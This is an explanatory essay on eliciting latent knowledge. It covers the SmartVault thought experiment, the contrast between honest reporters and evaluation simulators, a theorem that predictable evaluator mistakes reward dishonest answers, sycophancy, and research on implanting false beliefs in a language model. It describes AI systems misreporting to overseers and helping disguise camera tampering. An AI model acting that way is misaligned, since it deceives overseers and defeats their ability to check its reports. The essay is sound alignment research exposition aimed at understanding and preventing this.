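# Why feedback based only on what overseers observe may teach an AI to report what they expect

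## Two ways to answer a question the overseers cannot check

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. An AI system may learn things about the world that the people questioning it cannot check. ELK is the problem of training the system to report those things honestly, which roughly means giving its own best estimate of the facts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its best-known illustration in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation.

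A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In training by feedback, the model answers a question, an evaluator (a person, a group of people or another program) judges the answer, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the numbers to make approved kinds of answers more likely. After many rounds, the model has a habit that earns approval, but more than one habit may earn it. Scott Alexander gives a small example in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). A language model answers that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Its trainers mark this wrong, and mark as right the reply that nothing happens and only the superstitious think otherwise. They do the same for stepping on a crack. The model may now tell the truth, or it may give the same soothing reply when asked what happens if someone sticks a fork in an electrical socket. The trainers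 could settle that particular doubt with an example about sockets, but only because they already know the answer.

### What the reward can depend on

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a weather reporter, a program that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and then answers a question about the weather. During training, the developers see the same measurements. If the question is about rainfall, the program scores 1 when its answer matches the reading and 0 when it does not. But no instrument recorded sunshine. If the question is whether the sun was shining, the program and the developers can both guess from the measurements, which sunshine influences, but nobody can look up the true value to score the answer.

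Rainfall is an observed variable, which the evaluator can access directly when giving feedback, while sunshine is a latent variable, which the evaluator cannot observe directly. Friedl and colleagues draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the AI's decision and its reward. An arrow into a decision marks information available to the decision-maker. In the weather diagram, arrows run from sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the reward, but no arrow runs directly from sunshine to the reward. Two days with identical readings, one sunny and one overcast, must therefore earn the same reward for the same answer, so a program that somehow knew which day was sunny would gain nothing by reporting it.

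Whether a variable is latent depends on who is observing. Christiano and colleagues did not specify whose point of view they meant. Friedl and colleagues use the questioner's, so sunshine is still latent even if the program has its own sunshine recorder.

An evaluator can be cut off from a fact simply because they lack the means to observe it. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had seen the planet there. In September 1846 Johann Galle looked through a telescope and found it about one degree from the calculated position. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from the planet to Galle's judgement. An AI with a sensor that its developers lack has the same advantage over them that Galle had over people without a telescope.

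Access alone does not always help, though. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that steers by a camera and by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The drone streams both feeds to a person, who therefore has all the data it has but cannot interpret the LiDAR points. The shapes and distances of the objects around the drone are latent for both parties, since both have to infer them from sensor readings, but the drone may infer them far better. Another data feed would do little for this person, whereas a telescope solved the astronomers' problem.

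### The diamond in the SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has many sensors and moving parts, and its owners do not know how to use them against a skilled thief, so they have an AI operate the vault. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next if the vault carried out those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage should rate well.

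Under this arrangement, the owners only have to recognise a good result, which is footage of a diamond on a pedestal. They don't have to understand the actions that produced it. Some sequences of actions produce that footage by keeping the diamond safe. Others lose the diamond and leave a replica, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage looks the same in each case, so the owners give the same ratings. In Alexander's retelling, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Alexander points out that the AI might be perfectly able to stop him, but the ratings depend on the picture, so training can push the AI towards helping him tape the photograph in place.

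This case has both obstacles from the weather and drone examples. The evaluators can see the room only through the camera, and they have the full list of actions but cannot understand it.

Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they are unwilling to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan may still defeat cameras that watch one another, and owners who keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system are in an unstable position. Christiano and colleagues treat a person sent to look as one more sensor, and in their worst case the system incapacitates that person and writes the report itself.

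They prefer to ask the AI, because the predictor already seems to contain the answer. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond at the end of a long and complicated plan, and the camera shows one because the plan hacks it. After the hack, the footage no longer depends on what happens in the room. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor had to account for what happens to the camera, so its computation must represent the tampering somewhere.

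This inference can fail. A predictor that had only learned that footage of this room nearly always shows a diamond would predict the same frame correctly while representing nothing about hacked cameras. The inference is much safer when the forecasts are accurate across many plans, including plans that would leave a visible flicker. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer against a training method only if the system understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong and the system "knows" it is wrong. The best sign of that knowledge is that the system correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

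### Two reporters

The designers attach a second output to the predictor so that they can ask it questions. Christiano and colleagues call this output the reporter. It shares the part of the predictor that works out what is happening, but it produces answers in words instead of footage. The designers train the reporter on answers that people give. People cannot answer reliably about plans they do not understand, so the training uses plans they do understand. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering it attempts is extremely obvious, and people answer from the footage and the list of actions. The designers hope that the reporter will keep answering well when a stronger AI takes over.

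Two quite different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which others. Given the values of some variables, the net yields probabilities for the rest. The two nets can contain different variables. The predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is there. The person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

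An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, starts from the predictor's conclusions about the whole scene. It searches the points in space until it finds the diamond, checks which of the person's categories that location falls into, and sets the person's variable to that category. Then it reads the answer off that variable. If the diamond is in the robber's pack, the reporter says the diamond is gone, whatever the footage shows.

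An evaluation simulator, the "human simulator" of the 2021 report, uses much less of the predictor's information. It takes only the opening footage, the actions and the predicted footage, which is exactly the material a person would have. It simulates how the person would reason from that material and answers with what the person would conclude. It does not use anything the predictor has inferred about robbers and replicas, except what is visible in the footage.

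The table below compares the two. The first and last cases appear as a pair in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describes a contest for solutions that ARC held in early 2022. The middle case is the kind people can label during training.

| What happens | What the camera shows | What a person concludes | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | A diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
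| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | A diamond | Still there | Gone | Still there |

Training covers only the first two cases. On every example that people can label correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward, so the labels cannot distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues base their impossibility theorem on this kind of tie. The reporters give different answers when the stronger AI finds a plan that fools people, which is the case the owners wanted a reporter for. If the reporter is an evaluation simulator, the search for highly rated plans can still find such plans, and the reporter will give reassuring answers about them.

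Christiano and colleagues concede that a real AI system is unlikely to reason with a single Bayes net. They expect it to use a mixture of heuristics, correlations and other methods. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, and a method that fails on an easy, fully specified predictor does not meet that standard. They also doubt that honesty would be easier to train in a messier system. This defence seems sound for their purpose, but it leaves open how often ordinary training would produce the simulator, because the argument covers only what the labels permit.

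### From Christiano's posts to a formal problem

The worry predates the vault example, and Christiano and colleagues give much of the credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long been asking how to match an AI's picture of the world to a person's. They also regard an example in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016) as essentially the same as theirs. In it, one person places objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's webcam while another presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there. Her presses are meant to teach the AI about strawberries, but they record whatever gets her to press the button, including a realistic plastic strawberry.

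Paul Christiano developed the ideas that led to the SmartVault in a series of posts in 2021. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* considers a model that receives several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next. The model understands the world well enough to predict that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow. If it translates what it knows into words, it will mention the blackmail, but if it predicts what the people writing the training answers would have said, it may conceal the blackmail when those people would have been deceived. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* then describes the underlying training method on its own. Developers train the model on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it answers other questions honestly too, an idea Christiano says is not new. He calls the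 policy they hope for the intended policy, and the alternative, which answers well only to get a good training score, the instrumental policy.

So far the worry leaned partly on the AI having a model of people already, built for some other task and ready for reuse. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* does without that assumption, and its argument is close to the one in the SmartVault report. Write *q* for the question and ω for the footage. Let *P* be the person's probabilities over states of the world *s*, let *P′* be the AI's probabilities over its own states *s′*, and let *c* be a translation from the AI's states into the person's. In slightly simplified notation, the two candidate answers are:

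- intended answer = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P′*(*s′* | ω)))
- human answer = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | ω))

The second formula contains neither *P′* nor *c*, so what the AI has worked out can affect the human answer only through the footage it predicts. In Christiano's example, if there really is a cat in the room, both formulas give a cat. If someone has hacked the camera to show one, the first formula uses *c* to translate the AI's "faked cat" into the person's "faked cat", while the second goes through the footage and gives a real cat.

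The December 2021 report added the vault, the reporter and a long series of attempted solutions, each with a counterexample. ARC then held a contest, received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. It gave prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had already listed, and it published further counterexamples to the main families of ideas.

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues analyzed the problem with causal models. In their diagrams, a missing arrow shows exactly what the evaluator cannot see, which the camera story had left to intuition. They chose the name "evaluation simulator" because the mechanism that gives the reward need not be human. The precision of their diagrams depends on the assumption that the AI and its developers share a single list of variables, so that "sunshine" or "diamond" means the same thing to both. The Alignment Research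 Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, had described learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty. The weather reporter example needs no such mapping, so the translation *c* does nothing there.

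## Truthful, honest and plausible answers

Suppose an AI says that the sun was shining yesterday. The answer is truthful if it matches the facts, honest if it states what the AI considers most probable, and plausible if an evaluator would judge it correct from the instrument readings it observes.

Friedl and colleagues keep truth and belief apart by using two causal models. The true model records how the environment really works, and the agent's model records how the AI takes it to work. (An "agent" here is any trained system that answers questions.) Write *P*ᵀ for probabilities in the true model, *P*ᴬ for probabilities in the agent's model, *o*ᴬ for what the agent observes when it answers, and *o*ᴱ for what the evaluator observes when it judges. If the question asks for the value of a variable *Y*, the answer *y* is

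- truthful if *Y* = *y*;
- honest if *P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y* | *o*ᴬ) ≥ *P*ᴬ(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*ᴬ) for every possible value *ŷ*;
- plausible if *P*ᵀ(*Y* = *y* | *o*ᴱ) ≥ *P*ᵀ(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*ᴱ) for every possible value *ŷ*.

The honest answer is the value with the highest probability in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. The plausible answer is the evaluator's best guess, and it earns the reward in this set-up. The third formula computes that guess with the true model, which Friedl and colleagues admit is too optimistic. A real evaluator would reason with its own model, which could be wrong.

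Under the definition of honesty, every question is a request for the AI's best guess. A question could also be read as asking how confident the AI is, or whether it actually believes any particular answer. The difference matters when the AI is unsure. If it gives sunshine a probability of 40%, cloud 35% and fog 25%, its honest answer is "sunshine", even though it thinks that answer is probably wrong.

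### The football referee

A referee deciding whether a player was offside must rely on the linesmen, the assistants who watch from the side of the pitch. In the first version of the example, the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee trusts them. This time they report an offside that did not happen, and the referee calls it. The call is false, but it is honest, and no one in the referee's position could have made a better one. It is also plausible to anyone who has only the linesmen's report.

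In the second version, the linesmen never make mistakes, but the referee thinks somebody has bribed them. In the true model, an arrow runs from the player's position to the linesmen's report. The referee's model lacks that arrow, because he thinks the report depends only on which team they want to win. A player scores from an onside position and the linesmen report this accurately, but the referee ignores them and disallows the goal. He is honest and wrong again, but this time he had all the information he needed. An evaluator who trusted the linesmen would mark his call as a mistake.

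Better linesmen would help the first referee, while the second needs a better model of the world. Theorem 4.1 of Friedl and colleagues covers the case with neither problem. If an agent's observations determine the variable's value and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always right. A policy (a rule for which answer to give in which circumstances) is then honest exactly when it is truthful.

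"Settle" here means that, for every set of observations that can occur, the true model gives a single value probability 1, so linesmen who are right 99% of the time are not good enough. An agent counts as capable if its regret, the expected reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy, stays small under every shift in the environment, such as a wind gauge jamming. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the paper, shows that as regret falls towards zero, the probabilities in the agent's model approach those in the true model. Once the remaining error is below one half, the true value has more than half of the agent's probability and is therefore the agent's best guess.

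The borrowed theorem covers almost all environments with one decision and one reward that meet two conditions. First, the best policy must change when the world changes, since otherwise an agent could score well without learning how the world works. Second, the agent's answer must not affect anything else that affects the reward, which excludes a vault AI whose reports change what its owners do and then see. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent never misperceives its observations and that its model contains the same variables as the true model.

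The theorem depends mostly on the condition on information, which fails in the paper's weather example, where even the best program will make honest mistakes about the sunshine. The theorem also doesn't show that capable systems are honest, since a system trained to deceive could meet all the conditions.

Developers would like to use the theorem to reward honesty without reading the AI's beliefs, by rewarding truth instead. A weaker result would be enough for this. Suppose an infallible video review checks each call after the match, and the league pays the referee for every correct one. His best policy is to say whatever he thinks most probable, even though he will sometimes be wrong. But if the review made mistakes that he could predict, he would earn more by agreeing with them.

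### What people want to hear

An evaluation simulator gives the plausible answer. Saying that it tells people what they want to hear blurs the difference between what they conclude from the evidence, what they expected beforehand and what they hope is true. Suppose the owners of the SmartVault get a tip-off that a gang plans to smuggle the diamond abroad. Before they look at the footage, they expect to learn that the diamond is out of the country, but they hope it is still in the vault. The footage then shows a robber dropping it into his pack, so they conclude that the robber has it. An evaluation simulator reports that conclusion, which differs from both what they expected and what they hoped. In the usual story, with a hacked camera and no tip-off, the owners expect, hope and conclude that the diamond is still in the vault, so the story doesn't show the difference.

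How the evaluator grades determines which of these answers training rewards. Friedl and colleagues suppose that the evaluator always rewards its own best guess from the evidence. An evaluator who marked down bad news would instead reward the answer they hoped for, and one who barely looked at the evidence would reward the answer they already expected. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes a joke dialogue in which a model works out what its questioner is most likely to believe. When he asks for a superintelligent insight, the model blames all problems on his outgroup, and he is delighted. In this case, the answer he expects is also the one he hopes for.

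Sycophancy is the habit of shifting an answer towards the opinions of whoever is asking, so the answer follows their expectations and hopes more than the evidence. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, describes a test using questions with two possible answers, where the false answer is easier to argue for. When the user supported the false answer without giving a reason, the models did worse and were less likely to mention the stronger but less obvious considerations for the true answer. The user's remark contains no evidence about the question, so a system simulating a careful evaluator would ignore it. But if the user is also the evaluator and such remarks sway their verdicts, simulating the evaluator becomes hard to distinguish from sycophancy.

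An AI can also repeat a common misconception because it learned it from its training text. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that larger language models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and that still larger models later did better. A model that believes the misconception is honest when it repeats it. An evaluation simulator would repeat it only to an evaluator who believed it. A model that hallucinates makes up an answer, and may have no better information. When an evaluation simulator fails, the system has better information but does not use it in the answer.

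It may be impossible to tell from an answer's wording which of these has happened. The post on truth-seeking gives the example of somebody asking a chatbot in 1543 whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. One chatbot thinks he probably is, but denies it because the user is a clergyman and might get angry. Another denies it because the Pope does and it trusts the Pope. Both give the same reply, but only the first is dishonest. According to the post, a better chatbot would weigh the astronomical evidence against the Pope's authority, which the post calls truth-seeking. ELK requires less than this, only an honest reporter that passes on what the AI believes, including what it believes for bad reasons.

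Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Dishonesty in the formula's sense does not require intent. A reporter that reports a diamond in an empty room is dishonest if the AI's own model represents the diamond as gone, whether or not anything in the system aims to deceive the owners.

To measure lying, Ren and colleagues first asked 30 widely used language models about facts in neutral terms, several times each, and counted a consistent answer as a belief. They then gave each model a reason to say something else, for example in a press statement. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, and models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. This is a reasonable way to find lies under pressure about facts that people can check. It would miss an evaluation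 simulator, which gives the plausible answer to the neutral question too, because the benchmark would record that answer as its belief.

### Does the AI believe anything?

The formula for honesty depends on what the AI believes. Friedl and colleagues represent the AI's beliefs as a causal model, but they don't take sides on what it means for a real system to have beliefs. Some philosophers think a belief is an internal state that represents something about the world, while others define it by how the believer is disposed to behave.

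Christiano and colleagues list conditions that together would be compelling evidence that a system knew its answer was wrong, though they don't define knowledge. Two of the conditions are that the AI understands the question and that the answer is plainly wrong. The others concern how the AI's work depends on the fact in question, which in the vault example is whether the diamond is in the room. The fact has observable effects, which people roughly understand, and it matters for the AI's original task of predicting footage. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the AI's predictions. That feature is also helping in this particular case, so the AI's prediction does much better in the actual world than it would if the reporter's answer were true.

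A perfect camera hack doesn't obviously meet the last condition, since the footage would look the same with the diamond in place. A hack that leaves a flicker meets it more clearly. But Christiano and colleagues don't claim that every condition is necessary for knowledge, and they don't expect a formal definition before somebody solves the problem. Until then they rely on human judgement, which they think is good enough because every method proposed so far fails in cases where nobody would seriously dispute what the system knew.

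Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are less ready to take the beliefs for granted. They doubt that the usual ways of finding out what people believe will work on language models. An experimenter can offer a person a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows, and see which bet she takes. A forecaster will state her real confidence if her pay depends on it in the right way. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care about it. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false, and they set four standards for calling such a state belief-like:

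- Accuracy: the state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and does not change when somebody rephrases the sentence.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, for cities as well as numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

For example, a model might recommend taking an umbrella in the rain. To test whether it uses the internal state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, researchers could alter that state. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state.

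No single standard is enough to show that a probe reads an AI's beliefs. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled claims, and on those, truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe. Popular opinions can also be coherent. Probes face the same difficulty in ELK, where the evaluator's opinions match the truth on the training examples and may be perfectly coherent. Checking whether the AI uses what the probe finds might not help either. An evaluation simulator uses its estimate of the evaluator's verdict to answer, so a test based only on answers could misidentify that estimate as the AI's belief. The list in the 2021 report seems less prone to this mistake, because it requires a feature that helps the AI predict the footage.

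That list assumes that such a feature exists. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that language models represent truth differently in different kinds of statement, even in positive and negative sentences about cities. They allow that perhaps no state in a language model meets their standards. If so, they think saying that the model has beliefs would not be very useful.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) later tested parts of this by implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, and measuring how deeply it believed them. When they put a false fact in the model's instructions, it used the fact but often gave it up when challenged. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented the fact as true had a stronger effect. A model taught in this way that cakes usually bake at 450°F would typically apply the claim in related tasks and defend it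 in a debate. False claims that contradicted basic science were harder to implant. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. It is hard to say what the honest answer would be for that model, because its best guess depends on the task.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) discusses the four standards and cites a finding by Freedman and Toni that the degrees of confidence models report violate basic rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report more encouraging results for the strongest models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they put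 16 different questions and decisions to the model. They then tried to predict some of its responses from the others, using a single number per case that they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. Their predictions ranked responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of what the inferred number could predict.

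This answers part of the worry about behaviour, though Smolin and Wilder leave open whether the number counts as a belief. They also found that the number may be specific to a single run of the model. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. For a given case, about half of the variation in the answers came from which stretch of reasoning the model was continuing. The *P*ᴬ in the formula for honesty could therefore differ between two conversations with the same model. For ELK there is a further gap, because a system that consistently acted on the evaluator's opinions would also fit a single number per case.

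### When the AI's concepts differ from ours

An AI might have firm beliefs but hold them in concepts that do not correspond to the ones people use to ask questions. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. A person might think about solid objects while the AI thinks about atoms, or the AI might predict society without using the concept of individual people. Christiano and colleagues find such tidy examples useful but worry more about messy mismatches, where the AI's reasoning does not divide into anything people would recognise as a concept.

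Mismatch can leave honesty undefined. If *Y* is missing from the agent's model, then *P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y* | *o*ᴬ) has no value, so no answer is honest or dishonest. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a shared list of variables, and they don't say what answering honestly would mean without that assumption.

Christiano and colleagues allow for mismatch but restrict themselves to plain questions, which they call narrow elicitation. They imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party and the people ask whether there was miasma, the AI should ideally say yes, because something real caused the pattern they use the word to explain. If a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, it should say no. Christiano and colleagues still would not count a wrong answer here against a training method,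 because the idea of miasma is too vague to settle the right answer.

Other questions have clear answers even when the AI's concepts are strange. Suppose a person asks whether a chair is the one they were sitting on a minute ago, and the AI thinks only in terms of constantly changing physical fields. It should normally say yes. If somebody has swapped the chair for a lookalike, the AI would clearly be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation would still be wrong if the chair had been replaced one tiny piece at a time, although people could then argue about whether it is the "same" chair. Christiano and colleagues therefore care less about whether the chair counts as the "same" one than about why things look normal.

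Christiano and colleagues think that answers to plain questions may be enough for safety. If an AI can keep people alive and well, people can work out the harder questions later, and if it ever becomes unclear whether they are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. But plain answers can miss subtle manipulation. For example, if Alice asks Bob for a random number and tiny machines in his brain nudge him towards 7, an AI with a narrow solution may just report that the choice was random, since people have no concept for what happened. Christiano and colleagues accept this and hope to deal with such manipulation by other means.

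Friedl and colleagues also limit their claims to questions about the values of variables, leaving out questions about causal structure. This limit is awkward for the chair example, where the important question is why the chair looks the same. Developers could add a variable for whether someone has replaced the chair, but they would have to think of each kind of interference in advance.

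## How an evaluator's predictable mistakes reward the wrong answer

An AI may hold a clear belief about the diamond, in the same terms as its owners, and still earn more by saying something else. Write *D* for the AI's answer and *E* for the evaluator's verdict, meaning its best guess from what it observes. The reward rule of Friedl and colleagues is then

- reward = 1 if *D* = *E*, and 0 otherwise.

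In this example with invented numbers, the vault AI answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" in 1,000 training cases. In 900 of them, the diamond is safe. In 20, a thief takes it on camera. In the other 80, a thief takes it and hacks the camera, which keeps showing a diamond. The evaluator sees only the footage but knows these overall frequencies.

The camera shows a diamond in 980 cases, and 80 of those are thefts. So whenever the evaluator sees a diamond, it puts the probability of theft at 80/980, or about 8.2%, and judges the diamond safe. There is nothing wrong with this reasoning. The evaluator even knows that about 80 of its verdicts will be false, but it can't tell which ones. Now compare an honest reporter that knows about every theft with an evaluation simulator:

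| Situation | Cases | Verdict | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 900 | Still there | "Still there", earns 900 | "Still there", earns 900 |
| Theft in full view | 20 | Gone | "Gone", earns 20 | "Gone", earns 20 |
| Theft with hacked camera | 80 | Still there | "Gone", earns 0 | "Still there", earns 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 920 | 1,000 |

The simulator gets full marks while giving 80 false answers. The honest reporter loses one point for each hidden theft it mentions, so a reporter that mentioned only half of them would score 960.

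A more suspicious evaluator would not help. If it judged the diamond gone whenever the probability of theft was above 5%, it would say "gone" in all 1,000 cases. The simulator would then earn full marks despite raising 900 false alarms, while the honest reporter would earn only 100 marks. The footage is the same whether the diamond is safe or the camera is hacked, so an evaluator relying on the footage alone has to give the same verdict in all of those 980 cases.

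The honest reporter loses points only because it knows more than the evaluator. If it saw only the footage, its best guess would always match the verdict and it would earn 1,000. The same is true of the weather reporter, because its developers read the same instruments and this reward rule has them reason with the true model. The drone that steers by LiDAR would fit only if the evaluator had its own, less accurate model, an extension that Friedl and colleagues mention but do not carry out.

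### The theorem, step by step

Friedl and colleagues generalize this in their Theorem 5.1. As before, *o*ᴬ is what the AI observes, *Y* is the variable in question and *P*ᵀ gives probabilities in the true model. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, in some training situation, the most likely value of *E* given *o*ᴬ differs from the most likely value of *Y* given *o*ᴬ, both under *P*ᵀ. Someone who saw what the AI sees and understood the world correctly would then predict that the evaluator's verdict will differ from the answer they themselves believe.

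The theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. "Robustly capable" means here that the agent's answers earn the highest possible expected reward on the training distributions. The proof is short:

1. Take a situation in which the evaluator makes a learnable mistake. Call the most probable verdict *y*ᴱ and the most probable true value *y*\*. After a camera hack, *y*ᴱ is "still there" and *y*\* is "gone".
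2. An answer *y* earns 1 exactly when the verdict is *y*, so its expected reward is *P*ᵀ(*E* = *y* | *o*ᴬ). The answer with the highest expected reward is therefore *y*ᴱ.
3. A robustly capable agent gives the answer with the highest expected reward, so it answers *y*ᴱ.
4. The agent's own model is close enough to the true one that it also considers *y*\* the most probable value. Its honest answer would have been *y*\*, so the answer it gives is dishonest.

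Step 2 assumes that the AI's answer does not affect the evaluator's verdict. This is true if the evaluator writes down a label before reading the answer. But a real evaluator might read "the diamond is gone, look at the flicker in frame 312", check the frame, and change its mind, so an honest answer could be rewarded.

Step 4 is the weakest. It gets the AI's accurate model from a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which applies to agents that do nearly as well as possible after every shift in the environment. The detailed version of Theorem 5.1 requires only the best answers on the training distributions, a much weaker condition. A system that had only learned to say "still there" when the footage shows a diamond would also earn 1,000. It might have no opinion about hacked cameras, or it might believe that the diamond is there, in which case its 80 false answers would be honest mistakes. The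 result cited in step 4 also covers only variables whose values are determined by the AI's observations. So the proof is most convincing for a system that already knows about the hidden thefts, perhaps because it has learned to predict footage. ELK usually assumes such a system, but the training reward alone does not guarantee one.

The theorem also doesn't measure how dishonest the agent is. Friedl and colleagues call a policy honest only if every one of its answers is honest, so one learnable mistake is enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold. The simulator in the illustration gives the honest answer 920 times out of 1,000, but it still isn't honest by this definition.

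### Why random errors are different

Suppose instead that the evaluator learns the truth about every case but records the wrong label 20% of the time, at random. If the AI knows that a thief has taken the diamond, "gone" earns 1 point with probability 0.8 and "still there" earns 1 point with probability 0.2. Over 1,000 cases, a fully informed honest reporter would earn about 800 points on average. That is less than it got in the first illustration, but no other policy would earn more on average, because the AI cannot predict which labels will be wrong.

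The same holds when the AI is unsure. Let *p* be its probability that the diamond is still there and *e* the evaluator's error rate. The probability that the verdict will be "still there" is

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = ½ + (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½).

As long as *e* is below one half, this probability is above one half exactly when *p* is, so the answer that the AI considers more probable is also more likely to earn the reward. But the errors shrink the right answer's advantage. When the AI is certain, the right answer earns 1 point more than the wrong one with perfect labels, and an average of 0.6 points more with 20% errors, so training would probably need more examples.

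An evaluator that is wrong 8% of the time can therefore reward false answers while one that is wrong 20% of the time does not. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the AI can identify the cases the evaluator is likely to misjudge. In the first illustration, the evaluator misjudges 8% of all cases but 100% of hidden thefts, and the AI can tell which cases are hidden thefts.

Still, predictable mistakes favor the wrong answer only when the evaluator is more likely to be wrong than right. If camera hacks fooled the evaluator only 40% of the time, and the AI could not tell which hacks would succeed, reporting a hidden theft would earn 0.6 points on average and denying it would earn 0.4.

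Random errors can also reward the wrong answer. Suppose an evaluator overlooks a random 20% of thefts but never raises a false alarm, and the AI thinks the diamond is still there with probability 0.4. The AI's honest answer is "gone", but the evaluator will say "still there" with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, so the dishonest answer is slightly more likely to be rewarded. This is a learnable mistake by the formal definition, even though nobody could predict which thefts the evaluator will overlook. Friedl and colleagues are right to say only that an agent "may still" have a reason to be honest when errors are noisy.

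### What "capable" means

Much of Theorem 5.1 follows from measuring capability by the training reward, which is agreement with the evaluator. An agent that agrees less often than it could is therefore not robustly capable, however much it knows about the vault. The honest reporter in the illustration knows about all 100 thefts but doesn't meet the definition, because it earns 920 instead of 1,000. On this reading, steps 1 to 3 show little more than that an agent which agrees with the evaluator whenever it can will also agree when the evaluator is wrong.

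The definition of capability also affects what would count as solving ELK. Friedl and colleagues want a training strategy that produces an agent both robustly capable and honest. If capability means agreement with this evaluator, the evaluator's learnable mistakes make such an agent impossible. But they define a solution in terms of the "(pre)training" reward, which allows a different measure, such as how well the system predicts footage. An honest reporter attached to an excellent predictor could be capable by that measure.

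The theorem is still useful because it shows that a better optimiser or a larger model would not remove the conflict. Both would bring the system closer to the highest reward, which the honest reporter does not earn. Developers who trained both reporters and kept the one with the better score would discard the honest one. If the evaluator made no mistakes during training, the scores would tie, and the choice would depend on something other than the reward.

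But the theorem compares finished agents and does not show that gradient descent will reach the one with the highest reward. If there were 80 hidden thefts in a million cases, the simulator's advantage would be 0.008% of the total, and a training run might never find it.

### Asking for probabilities

An AI that can only say "still there" or "gone" can't express doubt, so developers might ask it for a probability instead. Statisticians have long known how to reward forecasters for honest probabilities, using scoring rules that compare the forecast with what then happens. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score from any other report.

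The best-known example is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who published it in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. Suppose a forecaster reports probability *q* for rain. Let *x* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and let the score be 1 − (*x* − *q*)². If the forecaster's real probability is *p*, the score to expect is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a score of 0.79 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%, so exaggerating lowers their expected score.

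The scoring rule needs the true outcome, however. If nobody knows it, developers could use the evaluator's verdict instead. Let *r* be the AI's probability that the evaluator will say "stolen". The same algebra holds with *r* in place of *p*, so the best report is *q* = *r*. The rule still rewards an honest forecast, but now it is a forecast of the verdict. If the AI knows about a theft that is hidden from the evaluator, its best report is 0%.

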